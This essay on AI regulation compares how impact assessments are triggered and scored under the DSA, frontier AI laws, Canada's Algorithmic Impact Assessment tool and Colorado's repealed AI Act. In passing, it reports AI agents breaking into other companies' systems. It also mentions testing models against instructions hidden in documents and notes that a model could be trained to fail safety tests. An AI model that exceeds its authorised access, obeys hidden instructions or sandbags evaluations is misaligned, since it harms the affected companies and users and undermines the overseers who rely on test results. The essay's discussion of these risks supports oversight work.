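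The rule's weak point is the word "critical". In the first round of DSA audits, at least three reports recommended clearer internal policies on when to start one of these extra assessments: KPMG's on AliExpress, Deloitte's on Booking.com and EY's on Google Search. None of the three auditors named a launch that should have had an assessment but didn't. As Albert points out, that would have meant proposing a threshold for critical impact. The auditors also asked for staff training, but they left each platform to decide what the policies should say.

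A regulator could make the trigger much clearer by listing features that always require an assessment, such as paying users for their time, opening a service to younger children or letting strangers message them by default. The list would never be complete, but a platform couldn't claim to have misunderstood it.

The DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users transfers less well to frontier models. It suits harms that grow with an audience, such as the spread of rumours before an election. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous on its first day, even with a single user, so audience size is the wrong trigger for assessing it.

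### Frontier laws: computing power, size and modification

Coverage under frontier laws depends instead on the model, and mainly on the number of operations used to train it. This trigger has advantages. A developer can estimate the number before training begins and has little room to dispute it afterwards. An agency cannot avoid a threshold of 10^26 operations by relabelling the system. The trigger also doesn't require a list of uses, which no one could write for a general-purpose model.

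The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks. California counts both, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds its threshold. A rival with better data and methods gets the same abilities from 5 × 10^25 operations. California's law doesn't cover the rival's model, although the model exceeds the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. As methods improve, increasingly capable models will fall below any fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold brings in models nobody is worried about, which is why the EU code's drafters asked for capability tests to supplement it.

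Developer size is a cruder filter. It spares small companies the paperwork, and the largest developers build most of the models that worry legislators. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is, so the FRONTIER Act's added test of development spending is an improvement.

Substantial modification is the trigger that most needs more detail. A model that could only chat becomes quite different once its developer lets it browse the web, run code and spend money. These changes can be made without further training, so the count of training operations stays the same, and the developer is the first to judge whether the change was substantial. Canada's list of examples would help if it were adapted to frontier models. New tools or permissions correspond to upgraded functions, and opening a model to the public after a trial with selected customers corresponds to a new group of clients.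 Canada's exemption for moving a system to another data centre would have to be dropped. Such a move changes nothing for people applying for benefits, but a frontier model's weights are worth stealing, and their location affects how easily someone can steal them.

Internal deployment is the biggest gap. Laws that require the full assessment at release rest on the same assumption as Canada's exemption for test environments, that a model still in the laboratory cannot hurt anyone outside it. That is true of benefits software running on old files but not of an agent with an internet connection, as this year's incidents showed when agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got into other companies' systems. The EU code's lighter tests during development cover part of the gap. California requires a summary of internal risks every quarter, but this fixed schedule creates the same lag as the DSA's.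 A company could put a new model to work on its own code in January and first mention it to the state in April.

Tying the assessment to an event would work better than setting a date for it. The law could require an assessment before a model first gets access to the open internet or to the company's own research systems, or before more than a set number of staff can use it. The developer controls when each of these events happens and would have a record of it.

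| Trigger | Where it applies | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision about a person | Canada | Any software that influences the decision, however simple | Tests, older unmodified systems, harm that involves no individual decision |
| A fixed date | DSA, yearly; California, normally quarterly for internal use | Gradual change that nobody flagged | Harm between one date and the next |
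| A critical new feature | DSA | Risky launches, in advance | Whatever the company considers less than critical |
| Training operations | EU from 10^25; California and New York from 10^26 | General-purpose models, whatever their use | Capable models trained more efficiently |
| Developer's revenue | California and New York, for the fuller duties | Established companies | Well-funded laboratories with few sales |
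| Substantial modification | Canada; California | Upgrades to a system already assessed | Changes the owner regards as minor |

No single trigger would be enough for frontier models. A workable rule would probably use the number of training operations as a simple first filter and list the events that require an assessment before and after release. It would probably also let the regulator require an assessment of a model that falls below the threshold but performs like those above it.

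### The objection from unknown uses

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks impact assessments are the wrong instrument for frontier models, even with a better trigger. He made the case in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, written after the 2024 US presidential election, when Colorado had passed a law requiring such assessments and several other states were considering similar ones. He was criticizing state anti-discrimination laws that would have made companies consider, before using an AI system, how it might disadvantage people by race, sex, age, disability and so on, whether or not anyone intended it.

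Ball begins with a case where requiring an assessment makes sense. A bank wants software that predicts which loan applicants will repay, and plans to train it on its own records, which reflect decades of discrimination. Until 1974, for instance, a lender could refuse a woman who had no male co-signer. The software has a single purpose that the bank knows in advance, and introducing it is already a large and slow project, so making the bank stop and check adds little work by comparison.

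A dentist with a small practice tries out a powerful new general-purpose model on some invoices and sample patient records. The model fills in the forms within seconds. In less than a minute, it has also designed a system that would cut the practice's paperwork by 80% and, without being asked, built a statistical model of what each patient is likely to need and a pricing scheme that could raise revenue by 11 to 14%.

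The pricing scheme could change what some groups of patients pay, so the dentist probably has to give the state an impact assessment and a risk management plan. The assessment must first state the system's purpose, intended uses and deployment context, which the dentist doesn't know yet. Trying the model in the practice would help, but as Ball reads the law, the assessment has to be written first. Having the model write the documents may not help either, because a badly written risk plan could also affect patients, so using the model to write it might require a separate assessment.

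Ball argues that when this is repeated across hundreds of thousands of businesses, managers will forbid staff to experiment, send every idea through a committee, monitor employees' computer use and stick to their first written AI plan. The benefits of the technology would spread more slowly as a result. Ball proposes exempting general-purpose models from these laws entirely and redefining discrimination in terms of intent.

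The trap in the story affects deployers, such as the dentist, and is easier to avoid than Ball suggests. The dentist is experimenting when he feeds the model invoices and sample records, and only starts using it when he charges real patients the new prices. By then, he clearly intends to set prices that earn him more. Canada's rule draws its line between the experiment and the use. A Canadian department in the dentist's position could test the model on sample data for a month, learn what it was good for, and write an assessment only if it decided to go ahead with the pricing. The paperwork automation might never need one, since Canada exempts clerical tasks that involve no judgment.

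One reader replied more bluntly beneath the essay that a business is behaving irresponsibly if it lets a system it doesn't understand reorganise its work and reset its prices. The reader added that even if an impact assessment is a poor check, having no required check seems worse. The dentist would presumably want to learn before elderly patients do whether the new prices fell hardest on them.

Part of the objection still holds. A careful deployer might have to write a new assessment each time someone found another use for the model, and a small practice has no compliance department. Covering only consequential decisions reduces the number of assessments, but a business that makes many such decisions will still have to write many.

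The objection is much stronger for developers, though Ball spends less time on them. The dentist can wait to see what the model is for, but the company that built it has to release it to millions of people at once, including dentists, landlords, police forces and teenagers. If an assessment form asked the company for the model's intended purpose and the groups it would affect, the accurate answers would be "almost anything" and "almost everyone". The company would either write hundreds of pages of speculation or give an answer too general to be useful.

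### Assessing hazards, or dividing the work

One way around this problem is to ask developers what a model can do instead of how it will be used. A developer cannot know who will use its model, but it can test whether the model can break into a hardened company network, and then consider what would follow if someone hostile tried. The EU code's four compulsory risks, and the scenarios developers write for them, work this way. Safety engineers treat chemicals similarly, since a factory can establish that a solvent is explosive without knowing who will buy it.

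This answers Ball for the most severe harms. Mass-casualty attacks depend mainly on what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, and a developer can test both before release. It works badly for harms that depend on how well a model suits a particular job. No general test can establish whether a frontier model will wrongly steer families' housing benefit claims towards refusal in a particular country, because that depends on the country's rules, the agency's forms and how much its caseworkers defer to the software.

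For those harms, the more promising reply is to divide the assessment between the developer and the deployer. The EU AI Act does this by giving developers duties about the model and requiring certain deployers to carry out the Article 27 rights assessment. In our example, the developer would test how often the model misreads payslips, whether its recommendations shift when only an applicant's name changes, and whether an applicant can manipulate it with instructions hidden in a document. The agency would use those results to assess what happens to a family after a wrong recommendation, which it knows more about than the developer does.

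Dividing assessment duties between developers and deployers depends on information passing between them. Colorado's 2024 law required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers documentation on the system's intended uses, testing, training data and risks, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law that replaced it keeps a version of this duty and also requires developers to tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time. Any divided duty for frontier models would need a similar update requirement, because a developer may upgrade a model on its servers while an agency is using it, leaving the agency with an assessment of a version it no longer uses.

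The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires a department that licenses proprietary software for automated decisions to obtain every released version, store it safely, and retain the right to test it or have outsiders test it. That is reasonable for a scoring program, but no frontier developer is likely to give a welfare department its model's weights, and the department would struggle to run them. An agency could more realistically demand access to a fixed version of the model on the developer's servers for as long as the agency's assessment remains in force.

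Dividing the duty to assess between developers and deployers can also leave some uses unassessed. Colorado's new law, as Goodwin explains, exempts consumer chatbots if the provider's acceptable use policy bans their use in consequential decisions. A developer can meet that condition with a sentence in its terms of service. If a small landlord then asks the chatbot to rank prospective tenants, the developer won't have assessed that use, because it banned it, and the landlord may not know that there are rules. The developer is best placed to notice if thousands of people are doing this. A good division of the duty would therefore require developers to assess the uses they can see happening, including banned ones, as well as the uses they intend.

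Ball's complete exemption for general-purpose models would remove the developer's half of the assessment, leaving deployers without that information for their own. This would make the dentist's problem harder, because the dentist would be the only person in the chain obliged to understand the model.

### Colorado's repeal

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions. The Colorado AI Act covered systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, health care, loans and similar matters. It required deployers to carry out impact assessments, run a risk management programme and take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of a "complex compliance regime" and asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect.

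Legislators tried and failed to rewrite the law in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session, where they only postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued, arguing that parts of the law violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and the US Department of Justice moved to join the case. The state attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the court considered the matter. On 14 May, Polis signed SB 26-189, which had passed both houses by large majorities. It repeals the assessment duty and introduces a narrower set of rules that start on 1 January 2027, subject to xAI's challenge.

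Supporters of the change thought the old law too complicated and expensive to comply with. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes heavy industry pushback and the governor's working group, whose proposals became the new law. Goodwin also argues that the old law told companies how to run their internal affairs, whereas the new one gives rights to the people affected, much as American credit reporting law has done since 1970. A company must tell people when automated software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the software's part in it, and they can ask for corrections to their data and for a human to reconsider. The new law also removes the exemptions for banks and credit unions and applies to software that plays a smaller part in the decision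 than before.

EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, takes the opposing view in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It objects that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements: the impact assessments, the risk programmes, the duty of care and the reports to the attorney general. It also argues that many of the organisations likely to use such software are exempt from what remains, and that individuals cannot sue under the law. The two accounts differ on exemptions, and both have some basis. Banks have lost their exemption, but organisations under the federal health privacy law remain largely exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Ball's dentist would probably have little to do under the new law beyond posting a general notice.

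The two laws would catch different mistakes. Suppose a lender's software marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. Under the new law, a woman who is refused a loan can learn that software played a part, correct an error in her file and ask a person to review the decision. If her file is accurate, she may never discover that the software also marks down everyone else on her street. An assessment before launch might have found that pattern if the lender had looked for it honestly, but it would not have helped her with her own application.

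Companies may do assessments anyway. The new law splits liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and voids contract terms that would shift it. Goodwin expects this to push both towards the testing and internal controls that the legislature no longer requires, because they will want proof that they took reasonable care. The state's privacy law may also still require a risk assessment in some cases. But regulators and the public will see few of these documents, and companies will write them with a future lawsuit in mind.

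Colorado's impact assessment duty never took effect, so it doesn't prove that such assessments fail. There are no Colorado assessments to examine, no compliance costs to add up and no applicants whose treatment got better or worse. Ball's predictions about nervous managers and monitored employees are untested, as are the benefits that EPIC expected.

The repeal is evidence about which assessment duties are politically feasible. Colorado's law applied to a very wide range of ordinary businesses, gave them two years to prepare, and met opposition from industry, the governor and eventually the federal government. During the same period, California and New York passed their frontier laws over companies' objections, and those laws put their main duties on a handful of very large developers. The comparison is loose, since the frontier laws deal with different harms and require different documents.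 Still, a legislature that wants assessments of frontier models would probably find it easier to begin with the few companies that build them than with every business that might use one.

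## Rating the risk

Canada requires an assessment for both software that renews fishing licences and software that recommends who may enter the country, but the two don't warrant the same amount of work. Officials therefore answer a questionnaire, a tool adds up the points, and the total determines what the department must do. The Digital Services Act has no scoring, and under frontier frameworks the rating depends on whether a model has any single dangerous ability. Outsiders can check Canada's score more easily than either alternative, but the same scoring could give a low rating to a frontier model that helps people make biological weapons.

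### How Canada's score works

The Government of Canada divides the questionnaire's 65 risk questions into six areas, worth up to 169 points in all.

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Public scrutiny, disadvantaged clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | What it can do, who built it and who answers for it | 9 | 17 | 10% |
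| Algorithm | Whether anyone can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | The kind of decision, such as a benefit or a permit | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, number of sources | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The sum is the raw impact score. The mitigation score comes from another 41 questions about safeguards, such as testing data for bias, keeping logs and consulting people. The maximum mitigation score was 75 points in October 2025 and has been 77 since an update in May 2026.

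The tool takes 15% off the raw score only if a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the project in one of four impact levels. The duties in this table come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text of the directive, which the board amended in June 2025.

| Level | Share of points | Top of the band, in points | Typical effects of the decision | Who may decide | Explanation owed |
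|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | About 42 | Little or none; reversible and brief | Software alone | A general one, published |
| II | 26–50% | About 85 | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | Software alone | An individual one with each refusal |
| III | 51–75% | About 127 | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision | As for Level II |
| IV | 76–100% | 169 | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision | As for Level II |

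Staff training, outside review and the seniority of the official who approves the system also increase with the level.

Suppose our welfare agency's housing benefit software gets 98 raw points. That is 58% of 169, so the software is at Level III and a caseworker must make every final decision. If the agency also earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the tool multiplies 98 by 0.85 and gets 83.3, which is 49%, or Level II. Under the 2023 directive, the software may then refuse housing benefit to a family without a caseworker's involvement.

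Rewarding good safeguards makes some sense, because an agency that tests its data and keeps proper logs probably runs a safer system, and the prospect of lighter duties encourages it to do both. But an agency gets the full 15% deduction with 62 mitigation points and none with 61. The deduction also matters only near the boundaries between levels. It moves a project from Level III to Level II if the raw score is between about 86 and 99. Because the deduction is a percentage, it is larger for higher scores, and a project with 149 of the 169 risk points could use it to stay out of Level IV.

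### Scoring an assistant for pay cases

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) handles pay for federal employees and has a large backlog of unresolved pay cases. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers a prototype AI assistant meant to reduce that backlog. The assistant gathers the facts of a case, compares them with the department's procedures and recommends steps to a compensation agent, who makes the decision. PSPC reported that the assistant had cut handling time by an average of 22% for one type of case.

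The assistant has a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 37 and a final score of 46, which puts it at Level II. These scores come from version 0.10.0 of the tool, an older and shorter questionnaire. It has around 80 questions and takes at least 35 minutes to complete, according to its start page, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*.

To turn the scores into percentages, we need the maximum scores for that version. An earlier Government of Canada page on the tool gives 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. The page doesn't state a version number, but these maximums are consistent with the published scores. Eighty percent of 46 is 36.8, so 37 mitigation points are just enough to earn the 15% deduction, and 54 less 15% is 45.9, which rounds to the published final score of 46. That is about 37% of the maximum. The score would have been 43% without the deduction,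 so the system would have been Level II either way.

Of the 54 raw points, 31 came from questions about data, 15 from questions about impact and 8 from questions about the project. The link to other IT systems added 4 points. The official rated the assistant's effects on people's rights, on their dignity and privacy, and on their finances each as "little to no impact", so together they added 3 points.

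Several answers depended on how the official understood the question:

| Question | PSPC's answer | Points | Another reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the system make assessments that require judgment or discretion? | Yes | 4 | No, because agents make every decision |
| Will it need data from an internet- or telephone-connected device, such as a sensor? | Yes | 4 | No, because it works from pay records |
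| How will it affect people's health and well-being? | Moderate impact | 2 | Little impact, because the only effect described is less stress for staff |

The last of these is the oddest, because a benefit raised the risk score. The question asks about "impacts" without specifying harm, and PSPC explained its answer by saying that less copying and pasting would make the agents happier in their jobs. The alternative answers would have removed 9 points and left a raw score of 45, or 30% of the maximum after the deduction. That is still Level II, so a fair amount of disagreement about individual questions would not change the rating. For a project a few points from a boundary, it could.

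A more serious problem is that the official seems to have had two different systems in mind. The prototype ran on synthetic data (invented records made to resemble real ones), and PSPC gave that as the reason the system would hardly affect anyone's rights or privacy. But it answered the data questions presumably with the finished product in mind, saying that the assistant would use personal information with a fairly high security classification. Some cases in the backlog are more than a year old. If the assistant gives bad advice on a real case, the effect on the employee's finances may not be small.

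PSPC earned the deduction for mitigation even though it answered that it had no recourse process, existing or planned, for employees who wanted to challenge a decision. The directive separately requires departments to tell people about any recourse they do have. Many of PSPC's other mitigation points were for planned measures, since the project was still in its design phase. A department gets credit for planning to keep a log before the log exists, which is one reason for the second assessment before launch.

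An outsider can work all this out because PSPC published each answer with its points. The Government of Canada also publishes the tool's source code, where each answer's label includes its points. For example, "item1-3" is the first answer to a question and is worth three points. No frontier AI law now in force requires developers to publish anything that an outsider could recalculate in this way.

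Publishing the weights also makes it easier for officials to get the result they want. They can fill in the questionnaire as often as they like, and their drafts stay on their own computers. A department one point short of the deduction can look for another safeguard to promise. PSPC qualified for the deduction by only a fraction of a point, but there is no sign that it did this.

### How the questionnaire has changed

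The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, an early version of the tool, had around 57 questions. The current version has 106. Most of the increase came from revisions in April 2023 and June 2025, and officials explained their reasons for both.

The 2023 revision added questions about why a department wanted to automate a decision. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies argued that departments had not always had a clear need for AI and that its popularity as an innovative solution made it attractive. They cited a 2019–20 government survey in which around 80% of federal institutions were exploring AI, with more than 300 projects under way. They decided against a formal necessity test because general criteria would be hard to define and apply consistently, and instead proposed questions for project leaders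 to consider.

The questionnaire makes a department explain itself in public, but a poor explanation need not affect its score. PSPC explained at some length that manual work could not keep up with the backlog, which is a real reason and useful for the public to know. It also ticked "use innovative approaches" as a motive, an option the questionnaire still offers. Its answers on whether the system would work and whether it had considered alternatives added no points.

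The 2025 revision was larger. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat said it wanted to make the tool clearer and more thorough, and to strengthen its treatment of human rights and disability. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the resulting questions. Departments must now consider whether a seemingly neutral variable could stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for race. They must also say whether the training data represents their clients, which people the system would harm most, and what would happen to people it wrongly included or overlooked. For our welfare agency, the last question comes close to the harm that matters most, which is wrongly refusing a family help with its rent.

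The revision also changed the balance of the score. Questions about the system, which had carried no points, now carry 17, and the maximum score for the algorithm rose from 6 to 15. The impact questions gained 10 points, but their share of the total fell slightly, from 33% to 31%. Consultation improved from a very low base, rising from 2 of 46 mitigation points to 10 of 77.

The version PSPC used included a question about whether the stakes of the decisions were very high. The draft in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024) also included it, but the final text left it out. The more detailed questions largely overlap with it, but none of them prompts an official to judge how bad the overall consequences could be.

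For *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two of the officials responsible for the tool and reported that the team sets the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others. Kaye also warned that people can misread a numerical rating, which can then create new risks. The officials have not published any comparison between scores and what later happened to the people affected. Such a comparison would show whether Level III systems do more damage than Level II systems, and Canada has several years of assessments to start from.

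### What a total can hide

A project that scores the maximum on every impact question gets 52 points, or 31% of those available, which puts it at Level II if it scores nothing elsewhere. If it also scores the maximum for the type of decision and for its risk profile, it gets 82 points, or 49%, and is still at Level II.

A regulator might use a simple formula to approve chemical plants' requests to discharge waste into a river. If the formula used a few water readings, no personal information and no machine learning, it would collect few points for data or for its algorithm. An error could poison a town's drinking water and permanently damage the river. The directive's description of the levels places decisions with very high, irreversible effects in Level IV, but the points could easily put the formula in Level II, where it could approve discharges by itself.

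Most real systems with severe effects will score higher than this because they tend to use personal data and complicated models, which add points in other areas. But a simple rule can do just as much damage, and the scoring is weakest for such rules.

The officials evidently noticed that the descriptions and the scores did not match. Their 2024 review proposed changing the descriptions to fit the scoring. Each level would get a longer description that also mentioned the type of technology and the sensitivity of the data, to reflect more accurately what the questionnaire covers. This makes the tool more consistent but does not help the town downstream.

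The instruction for unknown answers is harder to defend. The Government of Canada tells officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. On questions about risk, this rewards ignorance. If our welfare agency doesn't know how long a wrongful refusal affects a family, it is told to answer that the effects are brief. An agency that followed up 200 refused families and found some of them still homeless a year later would get a higher score, and possibly heavier duties. The instruction does make sense for questions about safeguards, since a department that can't tell whether it has an audit log shouldn't get credit for one.

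The 2025 questionnaire relaxes this slightly. Officials can answer "unsure" to a few questions, including whether the training data is biased, but they must explain why, which at least puts the uncertainty on the public record.

A department can also skip consultation without changing its project's level. If it consulted nobody but earned every other mitigation point, it would score 67 out of 77, or 87%, and get the full deduction. The new questions do require the department to explain why it didn't consult the people most affected, so anyone who read the assessment would see the omission.

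### Lists and thresholds

The DSA avoids these problems because it does not add up scores. It requires platforms to consider the severity and probability of each listed risk but sets no scale, so each platform can invent its own. If one platform rates the risk to children's mental health "medium" and another rates it "4 out of 10", nobody can tell which rating is higher.

The missing scale is less harmful because every designated platform has the same duties however it rates its risks, though it may do less about a risk it rates "low". Separate ratings also prevent a platform from offsetting a serious danger to children with a good record on elections.

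Frontier frameworks also rate each risk separately, but they attach consequences to the results. Under the EU code, a developer must hold the model back or add safeguards if even one of the four compulsory risks is unacceptable, even if the model is harmless in every other respect.

The two approaches suit different systems. Suppose, for example, that a regulator scores AI systems on ten risks, with up to 10 points for each, and uses Canada's four bands. It assesses the welfare agency's software and a frontier model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

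| | Benefits software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary risks | 6 points each, 54 in all | 1 point each, 9 in all |
| Help with biological weapons | 0 points | 10 points |
| Total out of 100 | 54 | 19 |
| Level when the regulator adds the points | III | I |
| Does any single risk reach 9 points? | No | Yes |

Adding the scores works well for the benefits software. Delays, privacy breaches, unexplained refusals and errors in the data fall on the same families, and they make each other worse. A family that gets no explanation is less likely to spot the error that cost it the money. None of these problems is bad enough alone to justify heavy safeguards, but together they are. A rule that required those safeguards only for a single score of 9 or more would let the software through without them.

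Adding the scores absurdly places the frontier model in the lowest level, even though it could contribute to thousands of deaths, because it is good at protecting privacy and explaining itself. No risk can score more than 10, whether it threatens fifty people or five million. The nine low scores also pull the percentage down without making the tenth risk any less deadly.

The regulator would do better to take catastrophic risk out of the sum and give it a threshold of its own than to give biological weapons a larger maximum. To lift this model to Level IV, that maximum would have to be about 248 points, which would give the model 257 points out of a possible 338, or 76%. But the benefits software would still have 54 points, now only 16% of the total, and would fall from Level III to Level I, which is too low.

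Canada's 15% deduction would also be a problem here, because mitigation points count against the whole raw score, whatever the safeguards are for. A developer could earn the deduction with good logs, data protection and staff training, none of which would stop someone from asking the model how to culture a pathogen. Under a threshold rule, the developer can require safeguards against the particular danger and then test whether they work.

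Canadian officials once considered something closer to a threshold. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an early draft of guidance, referred in its description of Level IV to a compromise that could cause "serious to catastrophic harm". Such a test depends on the worst plausible outcome, and good scores on other questions cannot offset it. The questionnaire departments use today has no equivalent test.

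*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission from the advocacy group AIGS Canada, calls for mandatory safety cases for advanced AI, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It works better than a points total for assessing rare disasters because the developer has to address the disaster directly. But it takes much longer to write and check, so it would be a poor replacement for a questionnaire that covers hundreds of modest government systems.

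Thresholds have weaknesses too. A model just below a threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it, and test results vary between attempts. Abilities can also combine. A model that is fairly good at both finding software flaws and deceiving employees might make a successful break-in possible without crossing the threshold for either ability. Developers can catch some of these combinations by testing whole attacks, but a regulator should still expect surprises near the threshold.

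### What frontier rules could borrow

The best part of Canada's system is the table of duties. A department knows what each risk level will require before it answers the first question. The Treasury Board wrote the table for departments, whereas frontier developers write their own tiers and safeguards.

A regulator could instead publish tiers for each severe risk. For cyberattacks, a model might enter the second tier if it broke into a standard test network without help in at least 5 of 20 attempts. The second tier might require outside testing and stronger protection against theft of the model. Two developers with the same test results would then have the same duties. The highest tier that a model reached for any one risk would determine its developer's duties, and no other result could lower them.

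Canada publishes the weights it uses to score risk, and rules for frontier AI could similarly publish the pass marks for model tests. Developers and outsiders would know how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use, how much human help is allowed and what counts as success. The test tasks would have to stay secret, because a developer could train a model on them, or train it to fail them. Outsiders could still argue about whether a pass mark of 5 out of 20 was right.

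The rule on unknown answers would have to be reversed. If a developer hadn't tested for a dangerous ability, or its test had broken down halfway, the regulator should treat the model as having reached the relevant tier until the developer showed otherwise. This would make testing worthwhile even for a developer that expected a bad result.

A fixed scale also needs regular updates. Canada reviews its directive every two years, which is reasonable for software that processes permits and pay cases. But a test for frontier models can become too easy within months, and a tier based on it would then include nearly every new model. The regulator would need the power to change the tests and pass marks between reviews, and would need to give enough notice that developers don't have to assess a model against rules that changed the week before release.

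## Gathering evidence and consulting those affected

Canada's tool turns an official's answers into a score, but the score can't be more accurate than the answers. The same is true when a platform rates a risk "medium" or a developer places its model below a danger threshold. To check these ratings, assessors can measure what the system does and ask the people it affects. Platforms have published little of what they learned from either measurement or consultation. Frontier developers are better placed to measure some dangers before release, but it is much less clear whom they should consult.

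### What it takes to call a risk low

A low number of successful appeals is weak evidence for our welfare agency's claim that its software rarely causes a wrongful refusal. Suppose families appealed against 200 of 10,000 refusals (2%) and won 2 of those appeals (1%). The agency would have learned almost nothing about the other 9,800 families, who may have missed the deadline or never understood that they could appeal.

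To estimate how many refusals are wrong, the agency could draw 500 at random and have experienced caseworkers decide them again without seeing the software's recommendation. If the caseworkers would have granted 40 of them, about 8% of the refusals were wrong. The agency could then check whether those 40 families had anything in common.

In one assessment, X reported that users appealed about 2% of the posts it had labelled as restricted, and that it overturned the label in 1% of those appeals. X took this to mean that the labels were roughly 99% accurate, according to *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague.

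The European Commission made its expectations clearer in May 2026, when it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million under the DSA for a poor risk assessment. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults the company for relying on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. A testing organisation working for the Commission as a mystery shopper found that a "very high percentage" of the chargers it bought on the site failed basic safety tests, and that many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Temu had also not properly examined whether its recommendations and influencer programme helped to spread illegal products.

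Temu could have bought and tested a few hundred of its own products for a tiny fraction of the €200 million fine, which it called disproportionate (moedani.online, *EU Fines Temu €200 Million for Failing to Protect Consumers*, 2026). Under a plan the Commission has since accepted, Temu must analyse its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*).

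The Commission also expects companies to address outside evidence. Meta bars children under 13 from Facebook and Instagram, yet research from across the EU indicates that roughly 10–12% of under-13s use at least one of them. In April 2026 the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because it contradicted this research (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). The finding is provisional and Meta can contest it. A company may well have good reasons to doubt an outside estimate, but it should state them and publish a better estimate.

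### What reviewers found in the platforms' assessments

The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a research centre at Georgetown University, examined the first round of DSA assessments, which nineteen platforms and search engines published in late 2024. KGI's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls the round an important step, because major platforms had never assessed and reported on these risks. But many companies wrote mainly about harmful user posts and neglected their own design. Snap spent seven pages on physical and mental well-being without considering its disappearing messages, its map or a feature that recommended adults to minors as contacts. YouTube did discuss whether its design could encourage addictive behaviour in children, and listed screen-time tools as a remedy, but didn't show whether the tools helped.

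ECNL compared what Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube wrote about fundamental rights in three rounds of reports, from 2023 to 2025, with recommendations it had drawn up with the advocacy group Access Now. The later reports were better organised, and every platform except YouTube now had a separate section on fundamental rights, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in the content. No platform covered the full range of rights in the EU's Charter, and none seriously assessed how its own systems affect users' privacy. TikTok rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without rating any single right, so readers can't tell whether free expression or data protection is the bigger concern.

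Platforms published some figures in these assessments and in separate transparency reports, but most of the figures don't measure what matters.

| Platform | Figure it published | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | It reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users complained about in half a year (51%) | How many wrong decisions drew no complaint |
| TikTok | It restored about 1.3 million items after more than 3 million complaints, and put the accuracy of its automated moderation above 98% | Why so many complaints succeeded if the moderation is that accurate |
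| TikTok | The number of items it removed proactively | How much illegal content it missed, and how many removals were mistakes |
| Instagram | The share of automatic removals that it later reversed | How many harmful posts it never removed |

The reversal figures may look worse than they are. People complain mostly when they think they have a good case, so YouTube's 51% doesn't mean that half of all its decisions are wrong. TikTok's two figures can also both be true if users contest only a small share of removals. ECNL objects that neither company discussed the matter in its risk assessment, where a reader would look for an explanation.

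Two advocacy groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, concentrated on elections and public debate. In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), they reviewed the second set of published reports, from November 2025, for seven services: Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X. They graded the five companies on four points:

- whether the company examines how its own design contributes to the risk;
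- how broadly it understands public debate;
- whether outsiders can judge if its countermeasures work;
- how open it is about who did the work and whom they consulted.

Of the 20 grades, 12 were "weak", 7 were "limited", 1 was "very weak" and none were "strong". The groups credited LinkedIn with asking whether its design could make harm worse, and X with recognising that people may stop speaking up out of fear. Overall, they found little substantive change from the first round. Companies still mostly blamed disinformation and foreign interference, and rarely studied what their own ranking systems amplify. The grades are the groups' own judgment, and another reader might have raised a few from "weak" to "limited". Countermeasures would still score poorly, since no company did better than "weak" on them.

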